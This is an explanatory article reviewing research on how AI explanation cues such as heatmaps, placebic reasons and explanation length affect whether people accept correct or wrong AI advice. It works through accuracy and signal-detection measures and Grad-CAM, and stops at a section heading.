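# How explanation cues steer people's acceptance of AI advice, and when steering becomes manipulation

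## What are explanation cues, and what would well-placed trust in an AI look like?

An explanation cue is anything an AI system shows or does alongside a recommendation to indicate why it made that recommendation. For example, an intensive-care doctor looks at a chest X-ray of a patient who is lying down. Software suggests that the patient has a pneumothorax, meaning that air has leaked into the space around a lung, and lays a coloured patch over part of the image as a cue. The doctor then has to agree or disagree. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* put six intensive-care doctors in almost the same position. They recorded their own judgement of each X-ray, then looked at the same image with the software's patches and recorded a final diagnosis.

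The patch is a heatmap (or saliency map), a coloured overlay showing an estimate of which parts of an image mattered most to the model's output. Other explanation cues include a written reason, the confident wording of that reason, and a robot's gesture towards the evidence. Any of these can change what the doctor decides, but it is much harder to tell whether the change is related to the software being right.

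### Content, faithfulness and presentation

The content of the patch is the claim that the marked region is the reason for the finding. The doctor can check that claim against anatomy, since a patch on the edge of the lung makes sense and one on the shoulder does not. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, but the doctor can't tell from the screen whether it does. Presentation covers the rest, including the colour and timing of the patch and the name on the label. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated correct advice more highly when it was labelled as coming from an AI than when it was labelled as coming from a human radiologist.

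People easily mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one, meaning one that accurately describes how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the convincing quality "plausibility" and show with an invented case that it can be unrelated to faithfulness. A system classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. Its designer has rigged it to highlight random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those outputs and do better at the task, even though every highlight is unfaithful.

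So an unfaithful cue can help people, and good results from users don't show that a cue is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every explanation loses something by simplifying. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same view to current language models.

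### Trust, and what people do

Acceptance means taking the AI's recommendation in a given case. Reliance is the pattern of acceptance and rejection across many cases. People overrely when they accept wrong recommendations and underrely when they reject correct ones, and the same person can do both.

*Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) uses these terms differently, keeping "reliance" for delegating a task and "compliance" for accepting an answer. In the delegation task, participants saw an image for five seconds and chose whether to judge it themselves or leave it to the AI. The AI's answer appeared only if they delegated, with a heatmap in some conditions. In the compliance task, participants saw the AI's answer first and then accepted or rejected it. This difference in timing matters when comparing results, because a heatmap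 that appears after the choice can influence only later cases.

Maehigashi and colleagues, following Lee and See's 2004 work on automation, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability, both overall and from case to case.

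People can manage the first and still fail at the second. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. In their third experiment, the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, which the participant had earlier answered correctly and with high confidence. Among participants who learned the right answer after every conversation, those whose chatbot had been wrong on all four previous questions accepted its wrong answer 21% of the time, compared with 67% for those whose chatbot had been right on all four. The latter group had learned the chatbot's record well, but relying on it led many of them to abandon a right answer on the fifth question.

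Participants who got no feedback rated the two chatbots differently on how deceptive they were, but they followed the bad adviser about as often as the good one (48% and 38%, a difference within chance).

People's trust and behaviour can diverge for ordinary reasons. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but think they are wrong today. Students in the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at maths but used it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) adds that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect behaviour independently of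 trust.

An overall correlation between trust and reliance can also mislead. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more also followed it more, with a correlation of 0.425 across all participants. Within each experimental group, however, the correlation was negative, at −0.35 in two groups and −0.17 in the third, where it could be due to chance. The positive overall figure seems to come from differences between the groups, and it would be a poor guide to how any one person who trusts the system behaves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

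### Accuracy and discrimination

Behaviour therefore needs its own measure. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI recommends the correct one with probability *p*. People accept correct advice at rate *a* and wrong advice at rate *b*. They end up right by accepting correct advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so

accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*)

Schoeffer and colleagues describe the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides. The difference *a* − *b* is discrimination, which measures how much acceptance depends on whether the advice is correct. Someone who accepts 70% of correct advice and 70% of incorrect advice has a discrimination of zero.

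Now add a cue that makes people more willing to agree. It raises *a* from 0.75 to 0.90 and *b* from 0.50 to 0.80.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct advice (*a*) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Acceptance of wrong advice (*b*) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (*a* − *b*) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy when the AI is right 80% of the time | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy when the AI is right 50% of the time | 0.625 | 0.55 |

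With the better AI, the cue raises accuracy from 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70 to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76. With the worse AI, the same cue lowers the same people's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. The cue raises acceptance of correct advice (*a*) by 0.15 and acceptance of wrong advice (*b*) by 0.30, so it improves accuracy only if correct advice is more than twice as common as wrong advice, that is, when *p* is above two thirds. With either AI, the cue makes people worse at telling good advice from bad.

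So better results alone do not show that a cue informed anyone. The gain at 80% comes from people agreeing more often with software that is usually right, and a flashing border around the answer might have produced the same gain. This is steering in the neutral sense of moving people towards a particular decision. Deciding whether it is also manipulation requires further argument.

Schoeffer and colleagues compare two imaginary explanations for advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time. At the start, people accept half its advice at random. Both explanations raise the accuracy of people's decisions from 50% to 60%, but with one, people accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct, while with the other they accept 90%, including every wrong recommendation. If a study reported only accuracy, the two explanations would appear equally good.

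Ideally, people would accept every correct recommendation (*a* = 1) and no wrong ones (*b* = 0). They can't do this when the AI's errors have no pattern they could spot. Schemmer and colleagues accept that, for the sake of performance, people should then always follow an AI that does better than they do on average and never follow one that does worse. The table supports this. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a doctor who accepted every recommendation would score 0.80, higher than in either column. A doctor who sometimes overrides the AI does better than it only by rejecting more wrong recommendations than correct ones. If *a* is 0.90 and *p* is 0.8, this requires *b* to be below 0.60.

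Radiologists may be a long way from that. In the mammography study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, they had a 78% chance of a correct diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was correct and a 72% chance of an incorrect diagnosis when it was incorrect. Taking these figures as *a* and *b* gives a discrimination of 0.06. This estimate is rough because the breast-imaging scale has several steps, so a radiologist's wrong diagnosis may differ from the one the AI suggested.

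The formula also applies only to questions that have a right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) deals with personal and moral advice, where there may be no right answer, so *a* and *b* have no clear meaning there.

### How experiments measure acceptance

An experiment has to include wrong advice to estimate both rates. The X-ray study with the two labels used only correct advice, so it can estimate *a* but not *b*. An earlier study, *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays each, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. But the physicians saw the advice together with the X-ray, so the study can't show whether a physician who agreed with the advice would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

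The usual remedy is to ask people for an initial answer, show them the advice, and then ask for a final answer, which shows who changed their mind. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of their 22 experiments. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first answer because they have already given it, and that people in many real workplaces are never asked for one.

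The other remedy is a comparison group that gets no advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, used this method wherever a study had no initial answers. If 40% of the unadvised group disagree with the AI on a case, and only 30% of the advised group do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 25%. The method works for groups but cannot identify which individuals the advice swayed.

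Berger and colleagues count only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. Their rates therefore differ from *a* and *b* above, which include every case where the final answer matches the AI's, even if the person held it all along. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. They were poor at telling correct advice from wrong, but underreliance was the larger problem, because the AI was right in 77% of all cases and people mostly stuck to their own view.

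They also split these rates into two quantities using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. One is sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The other is bias, *c* = −½[*z*(*a*) + *z*(*b*)], which is negative when people lean towards accepting. In the worked example, *d′* falls from 0.67 to 0.44 while *c* goes from −0.34 to −1.06, so the cue mainly made people readier to accept the advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found a similar effect in practice when it compared two designs of AI assistance. Accuracy was similar under both, but the design built around recommendations led people to decide on less evidence, even when they had professional expertise.

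### Measures of appropriate reliance

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of appropriate reliance: people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues object that this definition counts coincidental agreement as reliance. If the doctor and the software both see a pneumothorax from the start, their final agreement doesn't show how the doctor handles advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore include only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, and compute two ratios from them.

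- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Schemmer and colleagues reserve "appropriate reliance" for the stricter case where the person and AI together outperform either alone. Researchers have adopted the two ratios quickly, and Raees and Papangelis count ten experiments that take this approach. Another ten measure only whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

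Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the other half also saw the words that most influenced it highlighted. Relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9% with the highlighted words. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could be due to chance. The average trust rating hardly changed (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect.

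They conclude that the highlighting did more than make people agree. That is plausible, though the first result only just reaches statistical significance and a small drop in self-reliance remains possible. The design helps their case because they chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on exactly half, and at *p* = 0.5 an equal rise in *a* and *b* leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy with advice was 53.9% without the highlighting and 56.3% with it, so discrimination was about 0.08 and 0.13 respectively. The difference was not significant, and neither group was reliably more accurate than people working alone.

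Other experiments measure something closer to what the table describes. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to switch to the AI's advice when they should have (relative AI reliance) more often than explanations that only listed important features. But people given examples also held to their own answer when they should have (relative self-reliance) less often than people given no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as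 a sign that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

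## Why can an explanation persuade people without informing them?

An explanation can change what people accept even if they never use its content to judge the advice. They may respond to simply being given a reason, or read the explanation instead of looking at the evidence. A longer explanation may seem better supported. People may also conclude that the AI is competent and that it is responsible for the outcome. All of these could raise acceptance, but they have different consequences when the advice is wrong.

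### The mere presence of a reason

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information. The idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which experimenters approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason. They asked others, "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?", which adds nothing, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. They told the rest they were in a rush. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and large if the experimenter had more.

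| People who agreed | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues explain the small-favour results by a script, a familiar sequence that people follow without attending to the details. The script here is roughly "if someone asks a favour and gives a reason, comply", and anything after "because" counts as a reason. When the favour was large, people attended to the reason, and one that contained no information no longer made them more likely to comply.

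The evidence for this famous result is thin. The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the data in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). For small favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favour is even weaker, because the difference in effect between small and large favours is also 33 points but has a standard error of 19.

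Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more experiments at photocopiers. In the first, people agreed less often when the experimenter said they didn't want to wait than when the experimenter said they felt really sick, so people were listening to the reason. The other two failed to reproduce the original result, although Folkes had changed some of the wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the popular version, that any reason works as well as a good one.

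*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea in software. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones, which described the calculation and gave the system's certainty. Median ratings were higher with either kind of explanation than with none on all but one of the trust questions. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without them did.

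With ten people per group, chance alone would produce a gap of four to none about 9% of the time. The placebic wording also had some content. One message gave a vacuous reason, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", but it also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

A larger experiment gives the idea less support. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. After each practice case, one group read a placebic explanation, for instance that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. Another group read a useful explanation, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help. The average error was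 2.87 years for people who had seen no explanations, 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.52 for the group with useful explanations.

Both groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference in what they learned. But the placebic group was no more satisfied with the practice session than people who got no explanations, which counts somewhat against the view that any explanation will satisfy people. The experiment measured learning, not acceptance. Shymanski and colleagues describe mixed findings on trust and acceptance: Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, while Liu found that they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human.

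### Explanations that stand in for checking

Someone who reads an explanation may feel less need to look at the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by having 16 staff at one hospital, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers, wear eye-tracking glasses. Each considered six suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. They did this once with a short reason under the suggestions, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without.

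The median share of looking time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% without reasons to 23.7% with them, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Eleven participants found the reasons useful, and five said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted almost the same number of suggestions with reasons (4.50 out of six) as without (4.44), and their confidence hardly changed.

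Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the reasons replaced checking and served mainly as reassurance. The gaze data fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Reading the reasons takes time, so the schedule's share of viewing time would fall even if participants looked at it for as long as before. Average time on the schedule did fall, from 124 to 104 seconds, but Rollwagen and colleagues don't treat the changes in absolute time as reliable. Three participants never noticed the reasons. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in acceptance. Nobody scored the suggestions as right or wrong, so the results can't show whether less time on the schedule let more errors through.

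These reasons were probably faithful, because the system derived each one from the part of its scoring rule that the change improved most. So if people did rely on the reasons instead of checking, making the reasons more faithful would not have solved the problem.

### Length and apparent effort

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, varied the length of an AI's explanations for its route recommendations. The explanations were in Japanese, and the choice of route was a matter of preference. In the first experiment, an explanation raised both trust and acceptance compared with none, but 300 characters had no more effect than 100. The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, while acceptance was similar at 100, 300 and 1,000. Length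 did not affect trust ratings.

Maehigashi and Yamada put the threshold at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. It may be somewhat higher, since they report gains over the shortest version only at 300 and 1,000 characters.

The rise could be because a longer text can contain more reasons or because it can look as if more work went into it. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to stretch the same reasons over more words. The plateau counts against the simplest version of the second explanation, in which people take length itself as a mark of quality, because going from 100 to 1,000 characters had no further effect. The plateau may have occurred just because people stopped reading.

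### Competence and responsibility

An explanation can also change what people think of the AI. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI gave its own answer, and about half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced that answer. The model was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the experimenters altered some of its inputs until it was wrong half the time. They counted "negative consultations", in which someone dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

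After the twelve cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how much responsibility it bore for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these ratings. In the table, a negative number means that people who found the AI more transparent made fewer bad switches, and a positive number means they made more.

| Path from perceived transparency to bad switches | Estimated effect |
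|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through belief in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through responsibility placed on the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

Perceived transparency seems to have helped people resist wrong answers, but the trust and the shift of responsibility that came with it more than cancelled the benefit. Matschak and colleagues found no such paths for good switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. But the total effect on good switches was 0.174, almost identical to the total for bad ones. That looks more like a general tendency to follow the AI than a particular tendency to accept its mistakes.

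The experiment gives good grounds for thinking that trust, responsibility and bad switches go together, but it doesn't show that explanations caused more bad switches overall. The correlation between seeing explanations and making bad switches was just 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample this size. The experimenters randomised only the explanations, and people gave their ratings after making their decisions, so those who had often followed the AI may have called it competent to make sense of what they had done.

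### Where dual-process accounts help

Many researchers interpret such results through dual-process accounts, which hold that people sometimes think slowly and carefully and sometimes go by quick impressions. The Elaboration Likelihood Model applies this to persuasion. As *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026) describes it, people on the "central route" evaluate the argument, while people on the "peripheral route" go by superficial cues. Decisions made on the central route are more stable and harder to reverse than those made on the peripheral route.

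The accounts make testable predictions when a researcher can say beforehand which kind of thinking people will do. Higher stakes should make people think more carefully, so empty reasons should stop persuading them while good reasons still work. The large-favour column of the photocopier results fits this pattern, although the difference between 42% and 24% was not statistically significant. People should also attend differently to unexpected advice than to expected advice, and in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people's attention to the explanations depended on how surprising they found the AI's output.

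Emoji offer a cleaner test because they are a surface cue with no argument. In *How Emoji and Explanations Influence Adherence to AI Recommendations*, Kernan Freire, Jung and colleagues (2023) gave 194 online workers four everyday choices, about matters such as restaurants and machine repair, with no obviously correct answers. A chatbot recommended one of two options each time. Friendly emoji did not increase agreement, although Kernan Freire and colleagues had expected them to. On average, people followed 2.82 of the four recommendations when the message was plain, 2.71 when it had emoji, 3.22 when it had an explanation, and 3.27 when it had both.

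Adding an explanation made a significant difference when the message had emoji, but just missed significance when the message was plain (p = 0.057). People were making low-stakes choices for someone else, which is when surface cues should work best, so the result counts against the idea that any pleasant cue will sway an inattentive reader. It doesn't show whether people weighed the content of the explanations, because nobody saw a placebic one, which looks like an explanation but gives no real information.

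In other cases, dual-process accounts only redescribe what happened. A researcher can attribute people's acceptance of bad advice after an explanation to the peripheral route, and their rejection of it to the central route. Matschak and colleagues use the theory to predict that transparency will reduce bad switches directly but increase them through trust and responsibility, so a total effect in either direction would have fitted their prediction. They acknowledge that they did not measure which kind of thinking people used. Rollwagen and colleagues did measure attention, but people could look longer at an explanation because they are reading it carefully or because it reassures them.

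Paying attention to an explanation's content does not always protect people either. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment in a European public employment agency, where an algorithm estimated each client's risk of long-term unemployment. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features that had contributed most to the estimate, while those at three others did not. When the features matched what counsellors already treated as strong causes of unemployment, the counsellors became more confident in the final assessment. They almost certainly had to take in the content to respond to the match. But the features describe how the algorithm reached its estimate, not what causes unemployment, and Wan and colleagues argue that the extra confidence was unwarranted.

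### What each route predicts for wrong advice

If the mere presence of a reason persuades people, acceptance of correct advice (*a*) and of wrong advice (*b*) should both rise, and an empty reason should work about as well as a real one. In signal detection terms, bias would shift towards acceptance while sensitivity (*d′*) stayed the same.

An explanation does more damage when it leads people to check less, because checking is how they catch errors. Suppose people accept advice unless a check turns up a problem, and they check 60% of the time. A check exposes 80% of wrong recommendations and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct ones. People then accept 94% of correct recommendations (*a* = 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94) and 52% of wrong ones (*b* = 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52). If an explanation cuts checking to 40% of cases, *a* rises only to 0.96, but *b* rises to 0.68. Discrimination falls from 0.42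 to 0.28, and sensitivity also falls. This should happen only with errors that the evidence on the screen would have revealed.

If length alone persuades people, padding the explanation for a wrong answer from 50 to 300 characters without adding any reasons should raise *b*, and padding it further should add little.

Perceived competence and shifted responsibility concern the AI as a whole, so they should raise *b* even on items without an explanation. The increase from shifted responsibility should shrink when people know they will have to justify their decisions. The effect of agreement with prior beliefs depends on each explanation, so people will probably accept wrong advice when they already believe the stated reason and reject some correct advice when the reason is unfamiliar.

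## Do heatmaps make people accept more of an AI's wrong answers?

Heatmaps can make people accept more of an AI's wrong answers, but the effect is often small. The clearest increase occurred when people judged pictures of things they knew little about, such as similar dog breeds, and only with one kind of heatmap. With everyday objects, heatmaps made almost no difference. Many other experiments can't answer the question because they measure how much people say they trust the AI, not whether they accept its wrong answers.

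### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

The most common heatmap method is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which dates from 2017. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and found that 57% used Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which classify an image by passing it through layers of learned filters. The last layer produces a stack of coarse grids called channels. Each channel corresponds to a pattern the network has learned, and the number in each cell is higher where that pattern is stronger in the image. In ResNet-34, a standard network, the stack has 512 channels of 7 × 7 cells.

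Suppose the network has given a chest X-ray a score, *y*, for pneumothorax. Let *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the number in row *i* and column *j* of channel *k*. Grad-CAM then takes five steps.

1. For every cell, it calculates a gradient, ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), which is how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients over all *Z* cells of a channel to get one weight for that channel: *w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).
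3. It multiplies each channel by its weight and adds the channels together, which gives a single grid: *M*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).
4. It sets every negative number in that grid to zero, which leaves only the areas that count towards pneumothorax.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it on top in colour.

Setting negative numbers to zero hides any evidence against a pneumothorax, however strong. Enlarging the grid makes the patch look more precise than it is, since each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers about 32 × 32 pixels of a standard 224 × 224-pixel image.

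Averaging can also put colour in the wrong place. Suppose a channel has the value 4 on both the left and the right of the X-ray, but the score depends only on the left, so the gradient is 2 on the left and 0 on the right. The average gradient is 1, so the map marks both sides equally, with 4 × 1 = 4. This doesn't happen at the last layer of ResNet-34, where the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, but it can happen in other network designs.

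Even a perfect heatmap would show only which areas of the image affected the score, not why. On an X-ray, a fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. The map would highlight the same line whether the network had correctly identified a lung edge or misidentified a skin fold as one, and a doctor might find the highlighted area convincing in both cases.

Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* noticed a similar gap. They gave heatmaps the lowest average score of the techniques they compared, and one complained that the map doesn't show whether the AI is "confident about its predictions". Müller reviewed six studies in which researchers added information about what the AI had recognised in the marked area, for instance by showing similar images. In all six, this worked better than a standard heatmap.

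### Do heatmaps reflect what the model learned?

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. The second trains the network on images with shuffled labels, so that it has nothing real to learn. A map that reflects what the network learned should look very different afterwards. Grad-CAM passed the tests, but maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed and looked much like tracings of the edges in the image.

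A map can pass this test by changing with the weights and still mark the wrong areas, as in the averaging example. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, cite research showing that tiny changes to an image can radically alter maps that rely on gradients. They also tested three standard ways of scoring heatmaps automatically, all based on whether the map falls on the object that people had outlined in the photo. The scores correlated only weakly with how accurately people judged the AI's answers when they saw those maps. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero.

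People also have trouble noticing when a map comes from a broken model. In a 2022 user study by Adebayo and colleagues, which Müller reviews, heatmaps helped participants give lower ratings to an image classifier that had learned a misleading shortcut. The maps didn't help when the experimenters had reset some of the classifier's weights, as in the 2018 tests. Participants tended to ignore the maps and go by the classifier's labels.

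### Benefits, null effects and costs

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. By Müller's percentages, 26 of them found a positive effect, 33 found no effect and 14 found a negative effect. These add up to more than 47 because a study could find different effects in different conditions. Müller warns against reading much into the counts, since they don't reflect how large or consistent each effect was. Only 53% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance, and fewer than one in ten used experts in the subject of the images.

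The effect of heatmaps depended heavily on the task. In studies where people judged the AI, for example by predicting its answer or deciding whether it had a bias, heatmaps often helped, mostly when the AI was wrong. In studies where people judged the image itself, as a doctor does, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right.

The difference makes sense because someone inspecting an AI can treat a highlighted patch in an odd place as a warning, while someone making a diagnosis uses the patch to find the evidence. When the AI is wrong, the patch draws the diagnostician's attention to the wrong place or to a harmless feature. In one study, heatmaps led medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images.

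Some mistakes also don't show on the heatmap. If an AI mistakes one species of fox for a similar one, the heatmap still covers the fox. Müller suggests this is why, in three of the studies, heatmaps failed to help people when the AI's prediction was wrong. In another study, people with heatmaps agreed more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones, the opposite of what a useful cue should do.

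Heatmaps did help people learn to tell similar categories apart. People who saw heatmaps as feedback during training were more accurate in a later test. The heatmaps showed them where to look, which they needed to know.

### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

Nguyen and colleagues measured acceptance directly by showing 320 people a photo, the label the ResNet-34 network gave it and the network's confidence in that label, then asking whether the label was correct. One experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of photos that mostly show familiar things. The other used photos of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw only one type of explanation, and each group had 30 to 35 people.

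One group saw only the confidence score. Two others also saw a heatmap of the network's evidence, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that most raises the score for the label. A fourth group saw a heatmap of the most eye-catching object in the photo, made by a separate program that didn't use the network. The last group saw the three most similar training photos with the same label. The table gives the share of labels that people accepted, excluding photos that the researchers had altered to make the network mislabel them.

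| | ImageNet: all | ImageNet: correct (*a*) | ImageNet: wrong (*b*) | Dogs: all | Dogs: correct (*a*) | Dogs: wrong (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 62.3% | 85.6% | 39.2% | 66.7% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 64.3% | 89.1% | 40.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 63.0% | 86.7% | 39.7% | 73.3% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Eye-catching object | 62.0% | 83.8% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
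| Three similar photos | 63.6% | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.4% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

Most of these differences are small. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM raised acceptance of wrong labels by 1.4 percentage points and acceptance of correct ones by 3.5. Each figure for wrong labels rests on roughly 300 to 350 answers, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of seven or eight points. Only two increases in acceptance of wrong labels are larger than that, 9.2 points for extremal perturbation and 8.7 for the similar photos, both on dogs. These are only slightly above eight points, and the true margin of error is wider than that because each person gave many answers.

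A separate test supports the result for dogs. Across all the dog photos, including the altered ones, people who saw extremal perturbation maps or similar photos were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Grad-CAM made no significant difference. Nguyen and colleagues think the heatmaps marked a broad region of the dog without picking out the feature that separates one breed from another. Someone who doesn't know the breeds can't tell that the label is wrong, and the highlighted patch still looks reasonable.

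The confidence score seems to have mattered more than the heatmap. People who saw only the score accepted 33% of wrong dog labels when the network's confidence was below 30%, and 74% when it was above 80%. People who also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap accepted 37% and 80%. Part of the gap between low and high confidence may come from the photos, since an AI may be confidently wrong about dogs that people also misidentify.

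The heatmap of the eye-catching object is a useful control because it doesn't depend on the network. Across all photos, people who saw it were right 72.1% of the time on ImageNet and 61.7% on dogs, compared with 72.6% and 60.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM. If seeing the network's real evidence helped people, they should have done clearly better with Grad-CAM.

The heatmaps look more useful under realistic conditions. In the experiment, half of the unaltered photos had wrong labels, far more than the network would normally produce. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the ImageNet results to match its normal error rate, people reached 84.8% accuracy with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. Much of that gain probably came from easy cases, where the network was correct and highly confident. In those cases, people accepted 92% of its labels without a heatmap and 98% with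 Grad-CAM. As in the worked example of a cue that raises acceptance of right and wrong advice alike, agreeing more often improves accuracy when the AI is usually right.

After the same reweighting, every heatmap group was less accurate on dogs than a simple rule that accepted any label with a confidence score of at least 50%. The rule's accuracy was 81.1%.

### Trust in easier and harder tasks

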